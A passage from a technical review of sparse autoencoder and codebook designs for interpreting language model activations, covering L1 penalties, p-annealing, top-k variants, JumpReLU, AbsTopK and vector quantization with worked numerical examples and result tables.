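How much an L1 penalty harms the dictionary seems to depend on the penalty's strength. In another test, the team discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose latents from each dictionary. Dictionaries trained with an L0 of about 100 generally gave better reconstructions from just 10 latents than dictionaries trained with an L0 of about 10. The best L1 dictionary was nearly as good as the best gated one, although it came from an autoencoder with far more active latents. Gao and colleagues likewise found that training with a weak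 L1 penalty and dropping the weaker latents afterwards was sometimes better than training with a strong penalty. A strong penalty therefore appears to damage the dictionary, while much of the damage from a weak one appears to be in the encoder.

Better reconstruction did not clearly improve interpretability. Raters who did not know which design each latent came from judged 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. All the raters were among the paper's authors or their colleagues.

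Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, replicated the reconstruction gains at Anthropic. Gated and top-k autoencoders performed about equally well, and both clearly beat L1, even though the team had spent less effort tuning them. Blind scoring of 100 latents again found no discernible difference in interpretability. But at almost the same L0, the gated autoencoder had 4,998 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in the L1 autoencoder.

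The replication also had to unfreeze the decoder in the third term, which the original recipe keeps frozen. With it frozen, the decoder directions kept getting shorter while the learned scales, exp(rᵢ), kept growing. This looks like the old rescaling loophole. The replication did not fix the decoder directions at length 1, so shortening them could lower a penalty that includes their length, while larger magnitudes preserved the reconstruction. The original version prevents this by fixing the length at 1.

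### Moving the penalty toward a count

Karvonen and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU encoder and changed the penalty instead. Their method, p-annealing, replaces the L1 term with

λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)

and lowers p during training. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every positive activation raised to the power p approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. The method stops at p = 0.2, where an activation of 5 costs 1.38λ and an activation of 0.1 still costs 0.63λ. Under L1, the first would cost 50 times as much as the second.

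The one-latent problem shows how each penalty affects shrinkage. The table gives the value of a that minimises ½(s − a)² plus each penalty, with λ = 1.

| Signal s | L1 penalty | Penalty with p = 0.2 | Count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.94 | 5 |

Karvonen and colleagues kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to 0.2, because the penalty is not convex at p = 0.2. Its slope becomes very steep near zero, so a latent that is weak early in training may be pushed to zero before it has learned anything useful. They saw training get stuck in this way in early experiments.

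Lowering p also changes the overall size of the penalty. To compensate, each update multiplies λ by

Σ zᵢᵖ ÷ Σ zᵢ^q,

where p is the old exponent, q is the new one, and both sums run over activations from recent batches. The total penalty on those batches is therefore the same before and after the change. With a constant λ, the results were worse than with no annealing at all.

The team tested the method on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where a program can check properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, they found the latent that best predicted it and computed its F1 score, which combines how often the property holds when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the property holds. Coverage is the average of these scores. Annealed autoencoders consistently had better coverage than those trained with a constant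 L1 penalty. They roughly matched gated autoencoders in coverage and in how much they reduced shrinkage, without the extra training compute. In some chess comparisons, though, the gated version preserved the language model's predictions better.

Even the best autoencoders missed much of what the models represented. Their highest coverage of piece positions was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, while linear classifiers trained with labels scored 0.98 and 0.99. Combining several latents recovered more, with whole-board reconstruction scores of 0.85 in chess and 0.95 in Othello.

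Annealing p does not discourage merging. In the example of two features that always occur together, the penalty for separate latents is 2 at any value of p. The penalty for a merged latent is (√2)ᵖ, which falls from 1.41 at p = 1 to 1.07 at p = 0.2. The relative advantage of merging therefore grows as the penalty approaches a count of active latents.

### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Another problem with p-annealing is dead latents. When a latent's input to the ReLU is negative for every activation in the data, its output and gradient are always zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Brzozowski and Chung found that only about 73% of the 4,096 latents in a dictionary remained alive with p-annealing on Pythia-160M.

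One explanation for dead latents is that each latent's encoder weights, wᵢ, can point in a very different direction from its decoder direction, dᵢ. If an activation is s·dᵢ, the encoder computes s(wᵢ·dᵢ) before adding the bias, and this equals s only if wᵢ·dᵢ = 1. In trained autoencoders of several designs, wᵢ·dᵢ was close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for a substantial group. Latents with low values were less likely to reappear in a second, larger dictionary (correlation 0.65) and tended to have lower automated interpretability scores (0.32).

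Aligned training makes the product exactly 1 for every latent. It trains a free vector uᵢ and computes the encoder weights from it:

wᵢ = uᵢ + dᵢ(1 − uᵢ·dᵢ) ÷ ‖dᵢ‖².

For example, if dᵢ = (1, 0) and uᵢ = (0.2, −0.5), then wᵢ = (1, −0.5). These weights measure the latent's own direction at full strength and can still cancel interference. A feature along (0.45, 0.89) overlaps with dᵢ, but its dot product with wᵢ is almost zero. Forcing wᵢ to equal dᵢ would leave an interference of 0.45. In the experiments, this stricter rule, known as weight tying, also left fewer dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

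The constraint does not remove shrinkage, because the bias can still subtract from every signal. With wᵢ = dᵢ = (1, 0) and a bias of −1, a signal of 5 still gives 4. It therefore makes sense to combine the constraint with p-annealing. When Brzozowski and Chung did this, almost no latents died at any sparsity level they tried. The combination also explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most levels. At the sparsest settings, p-annealing alone preserved the language model's predictions slightly better.

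Aligned training also helped without annealing. It improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Its advantage was less consistent in a test of whether removing selected latents could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession. In that test, standard training did slightly better on Gemma when L0 was 110 or lower. Alignment also doesn't prevent merging, because a diagonal latent with both wᵢ and dᵢ equal to (0.71, 0.71) satisfies the constraint just as well as a latent that matches a single feature.

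## Top-k selection and learned thresholds

An L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, and it weakens those that stay active. Most recent sparse autoencoders drop the penalty and select the active latents by an explicit rule. Top-k designs fix how many latents can be active, while threshold designs set a minimum strength that each latent must exceed to be active, so the number varies between inputs.

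### Keeping the k largest

A top-k autoencoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, πᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ holds the latent's encoder weights. It keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 2, top-k selection turns the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) into the code (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). The main training loss is only the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Makhzani and Frey proposed top-k selection in 2013, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2024.

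Without a penalty on size, top-k avoids both shrinkage and the rescaling loophole. Choosing k also sets L0 directly, with no λ to tune.

On GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents, top-k reconstructed activations better than L1 at the same L0 and about as well as gated autoencoders. Its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary width. Even at equal reconstruction error, top-k increased the language model's loss less than the other designs did.

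For GPT-4, the team fitted a formula for the variance unexplained by a top-k autoencoder with n latents:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

At k = 32, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.36 for about a million. The second term, 0.20, does not depend on n, so according to the formula a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however wide the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a sparse code cannot capture efficiently.

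Top-k latents were also easier to describe. The team used an automatic method that explains each latent by short patterns of tokens, then checked how well the patterns predicted when the latent was active. The explanations for top-k latents covered over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as those for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms, probably because top-k selection removes many weak, spurious activations. Even so, the team judged that a large fraction of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning.

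### Reviving dead latents

A latent outside the top k has a value of zero and receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. It can therefore die even if its pre-activation is often positive, because at least k other latents always have larger pre-activations. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

They reduced this number in two ways. One was to start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder weights can move apart during training.

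The other was an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents on what the living ones miss. It works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the normal reconstruction leaves, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on this input, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an estimate ê of that error.
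4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, with a small weight, typically 1/32.

For example, if the living latents reconstruct (3, 1) as (3, 0), the error is (0, 1), and the auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct that error. The extra step adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder.

AuxK does not work equally well everywhere. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many deaths to the mean of the activations. If μ is the mean and the biases start at zero, each pre-activation splits into two parts:

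πᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ).

Only the second part depends on the input. If μ is very large, latents that point away from it have negative pre-activations on every input, and top-k always selects those that point most strongly towards it, so the content of the input hardly affects which latents are selected.

To measure the problem, Simon and colleagues divide the length of μ by the length of the vector of standard deviations, one for each coordinate. They call this ratio γ. For randomly initialised latents, the share that never reaches the top k is roughly

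Φ(t − C/γ),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The constant t depends on k and the width, and C on the number of inputs checked. With k = 64, 8,192 latents and 100,000 inputs, t is 2.42 and C is 4.26, so a γ of 5 implies that about 94% of latents are dead before training starts. About 20% have negative pre-activations on every input, and the rest lose the competition. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top k.

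AuxK speeds up the recovery of latents that are outcompeted for a place in the top k. It does not help latents whose pre-activations are always negative, which recover only as the autoencoder's bias slowly learns the mean activation. Subtracting the mean before training removes this delay. For AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The problem is much milder in language models. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model in their collection.

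### The cost of a fixed budget

Top-k activates the same number of latents on every token. If k is 50, a token that carries 10 features still activates 50 latents, and for a token that carries 80, the autoencoder has to omit some features or blend them. Setting k too low for the data in general also encourages blending. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed k was probably not ideal and that it would be better to constrain the average number of active latents.

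Training can also fit the dictionary too closely to one value of k. Raising k after training improved reconstruction slightly at first, then made it much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k active latents and weighted by 1/8, solved this problem but made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n·k largest pre-activations, wherever they occur. Consider two inputs with k = 2:

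| Input | Pre-activations | Top-2 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) |
| B | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) |

Top-2 and BatchTopK both keep four values in total, but BatchTopK keeps three from A and one from B. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. The total falls from 0.86 with top-2 to 0.14 with BatchTopK.

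A batch rule is awkward to use after training, because whether a latent is active on one token would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a single threshold at inference:

θ = average over batches of the smallest positive value kept in the batch.

In the example, the smallest kept value is 0.8. If the smallest kept value in another batch were 0.6, θ would be the average of the two, 0.7, and A and B would keep the same latents as before. The same threshold applies to every latent.

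The trained autoencoders used this freedom, activating a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents marked the beginning of a text and carry little information. BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than top-k at the same average L0, and it preserved the models' predictions better. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were as interpretable.

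BatchTopK still chooses latents only by the size of their pre-activations. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) instead predict how many latents an input needs. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of text passages from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear model to predict this rating from the activation at a passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings (0.72) almost as strongly as those of a small neural network (0.74).

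AdaptiveK converts the predicted rating into a budget between 20 and 320 latents:

k = 20 + 300 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(r − 0.5))),

where r is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and s sets the steepness of the curve. A passage of middling complexity (r = 0.5) gets 170 latents. With s = 10, the simplest passages get 22 and the most complex 318. Yao and colleagues first train the autoencoder with the complexity predictor fixed, then adjust both together, with a penalty that keeps the predictor close to its original form.

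At comparable L0, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs, including top-k, BatchTopK and gated autoencoders. The tests covered eight language models but did not include JumpReLU, the main design with learned thresholds. Training used only the last token of each of 250,000 passages, or about 15 activations per latent, whereas a standard benchmark uses 500 million tokens. A passage's complexity is only a rough guide to the number of features at a single token, since even a very technical passage can end in a full stop. Yao and colleagues report that token-level evaluation is also possible, but their main results concern whole passages.

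### Learning a threshold for each latent

JumpReLU gives latent i its own threshold θᵢ:

zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

This has the same form as a gated autoencoder with shared encoder directions, but the training is different. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the L1 penalty and the extra reconstruction term that gated autoencoders need, and penalised the number of active latents directly:

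‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The following table shows the results of applying soft thresholding, top-2 and two fixed thresholds to input A from the BatchTopK example. The calculation again assumes mutually perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, so each pre-activation equals the input's strength along one direction.

| Rule | Code for (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
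| Soft thresholding, λ = 1.0 | (2.0, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2.85 |
| Top-2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| Threshold of 1.0 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0) | 0.04 |

On this input, soft thresholding selects the same latents as top-2, but its error is more than three times as large because it subtracts 1 from each. If all the pre-activations were half as large, top-2 would still keep two latents, but the threshold of 1.0 would keep only one.

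A dictionary with more latents than dimensions cannot be orthogonal, which makes the choice less clear. For example, if the encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an activation of strength 3 along the first gives pre-activations of 3 and 2.4. Top-2 and both thresholds would keep the two latents even though only the first is needed. A trained encoder can learn to cancel some of this interference, but the selection rule only compares the sizes of the pre-activations.

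A JumpReLU threshold, like the on-off decision in a gated autoencoder, has no useful gradient. On a single input, changing the threshold has no effect on the loss until the threshold crosses the pre-activation, at which point the loss jumps.

The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. A slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs where its pre-activation was just above the old threshold. Each of these inputs gains some reconstruction error but saves the penalty λ. The derivative of the average loss is therefore

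(average extra error from switching the latent off at the threshold − λ) × p(θᵢ),

where p(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, or how often they fall close to it. With orthogonal directions of length 1, switching off a latent of strength θ adds θ² to the error. Training raises the threshold if θ² is less than λ and lowers it if θ² is greater, so it settles at √λ. In a real dictionary, the extra error also depends on the other active latents, and different latents can end up with different thresholds.

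Almost no pre-activation in a batch lies exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use those in a narrow window around it. When the training algorithm needs the derivative of latent i's on-off state with respect to θᵢ, they supply a made-up one, or pseudo-derivative:

−1/ε if πᵢ is within ε/2 of θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

For the latent's value, the pseudo-derivative in the same window is −θᵢ/ε. Only the gradient is smoothed, so the latent still switches on and off sharply. The team used ε = 0.001, after rescaling the activations to a standard size. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 inputs fall in this window. The average pseudo-derivative of the latent's on/off state is then −5, which is correct because raising the threshold by 0.001 would switch the latent off on about 0.5% of inputs. A narrower window would make this estimate less biased but noisier.

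The penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder weights and decoder directions learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do with top-k.

### JumpReLU against gated and top-k autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and top-k autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream and on attention and MLP outputs, at three layers. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently preserved the language model's predictions better than gated autoencoders. It was at least as good as top-k, and often slightly better. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train than top-k because it does not have to find the k largest values among all the latents.

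Bussmann and colleagues later found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at every sparsity level they tried. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK also preserved the model's predictions better at every level. On Gemma 2 2B, it did so only at k = 16, while JumpReLU did better at 32 and 64. The difference between the two seems small enough that which one does better depends on the language model and the measure.

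JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 latents, but their share of the active latents can be much larger. If 79 latents are each active on 10% of tokens, about 8 of them are active on an average token, out of a total (L0) of fewer than 100.

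The difference was less clear for latents active on over 1% of tokens, and gated autoencoders sometimes had more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a different penalty could reduce the number of very frequent latents in JumpReLU. They warned that this might also reduce its advantage in reconstruction, since gated autoencoders may already reconstruct activations nearly as well as is possible without such latents.

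Typical latents were about equally interpretable in all three designs. Five people rated a total of 405 latents without knowing which design each came from, and the distributions of ratings were similar across designs. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than gated autoencoders on an automated test in which a language model predicted each latent's activations from a written description. Scores on this test varied much more within each design than between designs.

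### Three rules from three penalties

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that soft thresholding, JumpReLU and top-k solve the same problem with different penalties. Given the pre-activations π, each rule returns the code z that minimises

½‖z − π‖² + penalty(z).

Mathematicians call the function that maps π to this best z the proximal operator of the penalty. If z cannot be negative, three penalties give the familiar rules:

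| Penalty | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| λ × the sum of the values | Soft thresholding, which subtracts λ |
| λ × the number of active latents | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| Zero for up to k active latents, infinite for more | Top-k |

The threshold √(2λ) is the break-even point from the one-latent problem in the discussion of L1. The thresholds of 0.8 and 1.0 in the example correspond to λ = 0.32 and λ = 0.5. (The JumpReLU training loss has no factor of ½, so its threshold in the orthogonal case is √λ instead of √(2λ).)

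The same idea explains the form of the encoder. A standard algorithm for finding a sparse code, proximal gradient descent, starts with every latent at zero. It takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, applies the proximal operator, and repeats. With a step size of 1, the first round gives

z = prox(Dᵀ(x − c)),

where D holds the decoder directions and c is the decoder's constant vector. A sparse autoencoder stops here but replaces Dᵀ and the constant with learned encoder weights and biases. If the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1, one round already gives the best possible code. Otherwise it gives only an approximation, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that encoders with several rounds might do better.

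### Codes with negative values

All three penalties are used with latents that cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits opposite meanings into separate latents. If a language model represents "male" and "female" as opposite ends of one direction, a non-negative code needs one latent with decoder direction d and another with −d. A signed code could represent both with a single latent, distinguished by its sign.

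AbsTopK keeps the k values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. With k = 2, it turns the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, −2.0, 0.2) into (3.0, 0, −2.0, 0), while ordinary top-k would return (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). With orthogonal directions, the squared error would be 1.48 for AbsTopK and 4.04 for top-k.

Among autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. It also outperformed top-k and JumpReLU on a set of seven tasks. One of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

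They also tested steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by modifying its activations along a chosen direction. They aimed to make models respond more safely to harmful requests, as measured by HarmBench, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One of the methods they compared was difference in means, which needs labelled examples and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts.

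| Method | Qwen3-4B: HarmBench | Qwen3-4B: MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| Top-k | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

*Layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. Higher scores are better.*

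All the methods made the models much safer, so they differ most clearly in how much they reduced general capability. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with JumpReLU lowered the MMLU score by 4.0 points, while steering with AbsTopK lowered it by 1.2. AbsTopK performed about as well as difference in means, and it doesn't need labels to learn its directions.

These results do not show that opposite meanings usually share a direction. A signed latent can add either d or −d, so an AbsTopK dictionary offers twice as many directions as a non-negative one of the same width. Some of its advantage in reconstruction could come from this extra capacity, so a fairer test would give top-k twice as many latents. The reconstruction comparison also varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting its threshold by hand, which loses the benefit of training each threshold. The two signs of a latent may have unrelated meanings,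 so anyone interpreting an AbsTopK latent has to check each sign separately.

### The rules in large released suites

Training autoencoders on every layer of a large language model is expensive, so many researchers rely on suites that others have released. The major 2024 releases used different activation rules, with top-k in Llama Scope and JumpReLU in the first Gemma Scope. Suites released since then also differ in the rule they use.

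McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose JumpReLU for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They describe it as a slight improvement over other designs in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and they value the control it allows over training. An ordinary count penalty always pushes L0 down, so the final L0 depends on λ. They replaced it with

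λ × (2/T) × (number of active latents − T)²,

where T is the target. With T = 50, an input with 60 active latents costs 4λ, and one with exactly 50 costs nothing. This gives JumpReLU much of the convenience of choosing k. But if the formula applies to each input separately, as written, it also discourages simple inputs from using fewer latents than the target and complex ones from using more.

JumpReLU also made it possible to penalise very frequent latents. A latent's frequency is the average of its on-off state over a batch, so the same pseudo-derivative can train its threshold to lower it. With a strong penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. In their automated tests, frequent latents were slightly less interpretable than rare ones, which supports using the penalty. Google DeepMind (2025) released the suite in December 2025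 and also highlights its use of Matryoshka training, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses top-k, with k set to 50 or 100, for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its training description does not explain the choice. The team added AuxK with the usual weight of 1/32, and almost all the autoencoders had a negligible number of dead latents. They also removed activations of extreme length, many of them from the first token of a text, to keep training stable.

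In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate suite of JumpReLU autoencoders on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They cite JumpReLU's slight advantage over gated and top-k autoencoders in earlier work, its good performance in Gemma Scope, and the way it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. They did not train top-k autoencoders on the same models for comparison, so their choice rests mainly on results from Gemma.

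## Codebooks, binary codes and text as bottlenecks

Sparse autoencoders limit which latents are active but let each active latent take any strength. A discrete bottleneck instead maps every activation to one of a finite number of codes. Some designs use vectors chosen from a list, others use latents that are only on or off, and a recent one uses a description in English.

### Choosing the nearest vector

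Vector quantization replaces an activation x with the closest entry in a codebook e₁, e₂, …, e_K:

x̂ = e_j, where j is the index that minimises ‖x − e_j‖.

The code is the number j, so it carries at most log₂K bits, or about 13 for a codebook of 10,000 entries. A single entry has to represent everything about the activation. If 30 properties can each be present or absent independently, there are about a billion combinations, and no practical codebook has an entry for each. Designs that add several entries avoid this problem because the same entry can appear in many combinations.

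Like a JumpReLU threshold, the choice of entry has no useful gradient, so any network that feeds the codebook would learn nothing. The straight-through estimator uses the chosen entry in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats the codebook as if it had copied its input. Suppose x is (3, 1), the nearest entry is (4, 1), and the gradient of the loss at that entry is (0.5, 0). The estimator passes (0.5, 0) back to x.

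This approximation is more accurate when x is close to its entry, so many designs add a commitment loss, a multiple of ‖x − e_j‖² that pulls x towards the entry while holding the entry fixed. Each entry moves towards the activations assigned to it, either by gradient descent or by tracking their running average.

### Codebook Features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks inside the language model itself. Each one processes an activation in three steps:

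1. Compute the cosine similarity between the activation and every entry.
2. Select the k most similar entries.
3. Add them together at their stored lengths and pass on the sum in place of the activation.

For example, suppose a codebook has the entries (2, 0), (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−1, 1), and k = 2. The activation (3, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.71, 0.32 and −0.45 with these entries, so the output is the sum of the first two, (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2). The activation (6, 2) points in the same direction and gives the same output. Top-k selection in a sparse autoencoder also keeps only a few units, but it would preserve the doubled strength.

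The codebooks act on the output of each attention head, each MLP, or both, before that output joins the residual stream. The team then fine-tunes the whole language model to predict text with the codebooks in place. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the codebook entries could grow without limit. To prevent this, a second loss, which trains only the entries, penalises the squared distance between the codebook's output and the original activation.

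Choosing 8 of 10,000 codebook entries, ignoring order, conveys about 91 bits, which is log₂ of the number of possible choices. A sparse autoencoder with 8 of 10,000 latents active needs the same 91 bits to record which ones are active, plus 128 bits for their strengths at 16 bits each. An activation with 1,024 coordinates at that precision takes 16,384 bits.

The limit is much looser for the model as a whole. The largest model Tamkin and colleagues trained has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. With a codebook on every head, the 384 codebooks can together transmit almost 35,000 bits per token.

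### Recovering the states of a known machine

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They generated sequences from a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to 10 others with equal probability. A small transformer received the state numbers one digit at a time and had to learn which transitions were valid.

| Codebooks on | k | Valid transitions |
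|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

*The codebooks had between 2,000 and 20,000 entries.*

The team analysed the version with k = 1 on both components. In its later MLP layers, they found some entries that were active only on a particular state and others that were active on a particular digit following a particular state. There are 686 of these state-and-digit combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, too few for each combination to have its own neuron.

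When an entry for a state was active, that state was present 97.1% of the time on average. The neurons that best detected each state averaged 70.5%, with thresholds set to catch the same share of the state's occurrences. Replacing the active entries in the MLP layers with those for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the other state's successors.

The model that produced these clean entries performs worst in the table. Raising k restores performance, but many entries are then active at once, and a single entry may no longer identify a state. Even with k = 1, some entries in later layers covered several states, usually states with similar predictions for what came next.

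### Language models with codebooks

The same team fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family on Wikipedia articles. Its loss shows what different codebooks cost.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
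| 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, grouped MLP codebooks, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With k = 8 on the attention heads, the codebooks reduced performance about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. MLP outputs were harder to compress, and raising k brought diminishing returns.

Grouped codebooks worked better than ordinary ones. They split each MLP output into 16 equal chunks and give each chunk its own smaller codebook. This allows many combinations from few entries. For example, two chunks with 100 entries each allow 10,000 combinations. However, the grouped version also used a codebook learning rate ten times higher, which by itself raised accuracy by 4–5%. If ordinary codebooks would have gained from the same change, the table overstates the benefit of grouping.

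To steer the model, the team looked for entries that stayed active through most of a passage on one topic, then forced those entries on while the model wrote. Replacing all 8 active entries in each affected codebook raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%, and the share that mentioned songs from 20% to 85%. Replacing only one entry per codebook raised the shares to 47.5% and 32.5%. The team used a simple keyword search to decide whether a text was on topic, so these figures do not measure how well the text reads. Because the entries have a fixed length, the user does not have to tune a steering strength.

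Fine-tuning the language model was essential. Freezing it and training only the attention codebooks reduced next-token accuracy on Wikipedia from 46.2% to 31.2%. Training the codebooks on reconstruction error alone, as one would train a sparse autoencoder, gave 28.4%. On the state machine, the share of valid transitions fell from 96.4% to 58.5% with the frozen model and 43.4% with reconstruction training. A codebook model is therefore partly a new model with internal states that fit the bottleneck, so what researchers learn from its codebook entries may not hold for the original.

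### Quantizing across layers

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a codebook to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. Information in the residual stream tends to persist from layer to layer, and the method is meant to capture it with one codebook entry instead of finding it again at each layer. An encoder slightly adjusts each lower-layer activation, the codebook replaces the result with one of 400 entries, and a small transformer predicts the higher-layer activations for the whole text.

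The codebook entry assigned to a word depends on its context as well as on the word itself. In a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the word "entertainment" was assigned to one entry in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews accounted for 91% of the tokens assigned to the first entry, and positive reviews for 97% of those assigned to the second.

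To test whether the entries mattered, the team found the most influential token in each text and removed its entry's direction from the vector that represents the whole text. They measured how much worse a classifier performed on the resulting vector. Their method caused the largest drop in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, which was more combinations than for any alternative, including sparse autoencoders. On Llama-2-7B, though, ordinary clustering caused a larger drop than their method on all three datasets.

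The largest drop was on film reviews, where the classifier's accuracy with RoBERTa fell from 88% to 6%. There are two classes, so a classifier with no useful information would score about 50%. The score of 6% means that removing the direction reversed most of the classifier's answers, so the vector still contained information about the class.

In one study, 14 people guessed how the model had classified each of 19 reviews, seeing only word clouds made from the tokens assigned to a codebook entry. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% when the word clouds came from clustering. The study did not include sparse autoencoders.

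The codebook is also an incomplete bottleneck here, because the transformer that makes the prediction receives the encoder's unquantized output too. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the entries hold the relevant information. Closing this bypass made the removal test less effective in 7 of 9 settings.

### Codebook collapse

A codebook collapses when most inputs select the same few entries. An entry that no input selects gets no updates, while popular entries move closer to the data and attract even more inputs. Dead latents in a top-k autoencoder arise in a similar way.

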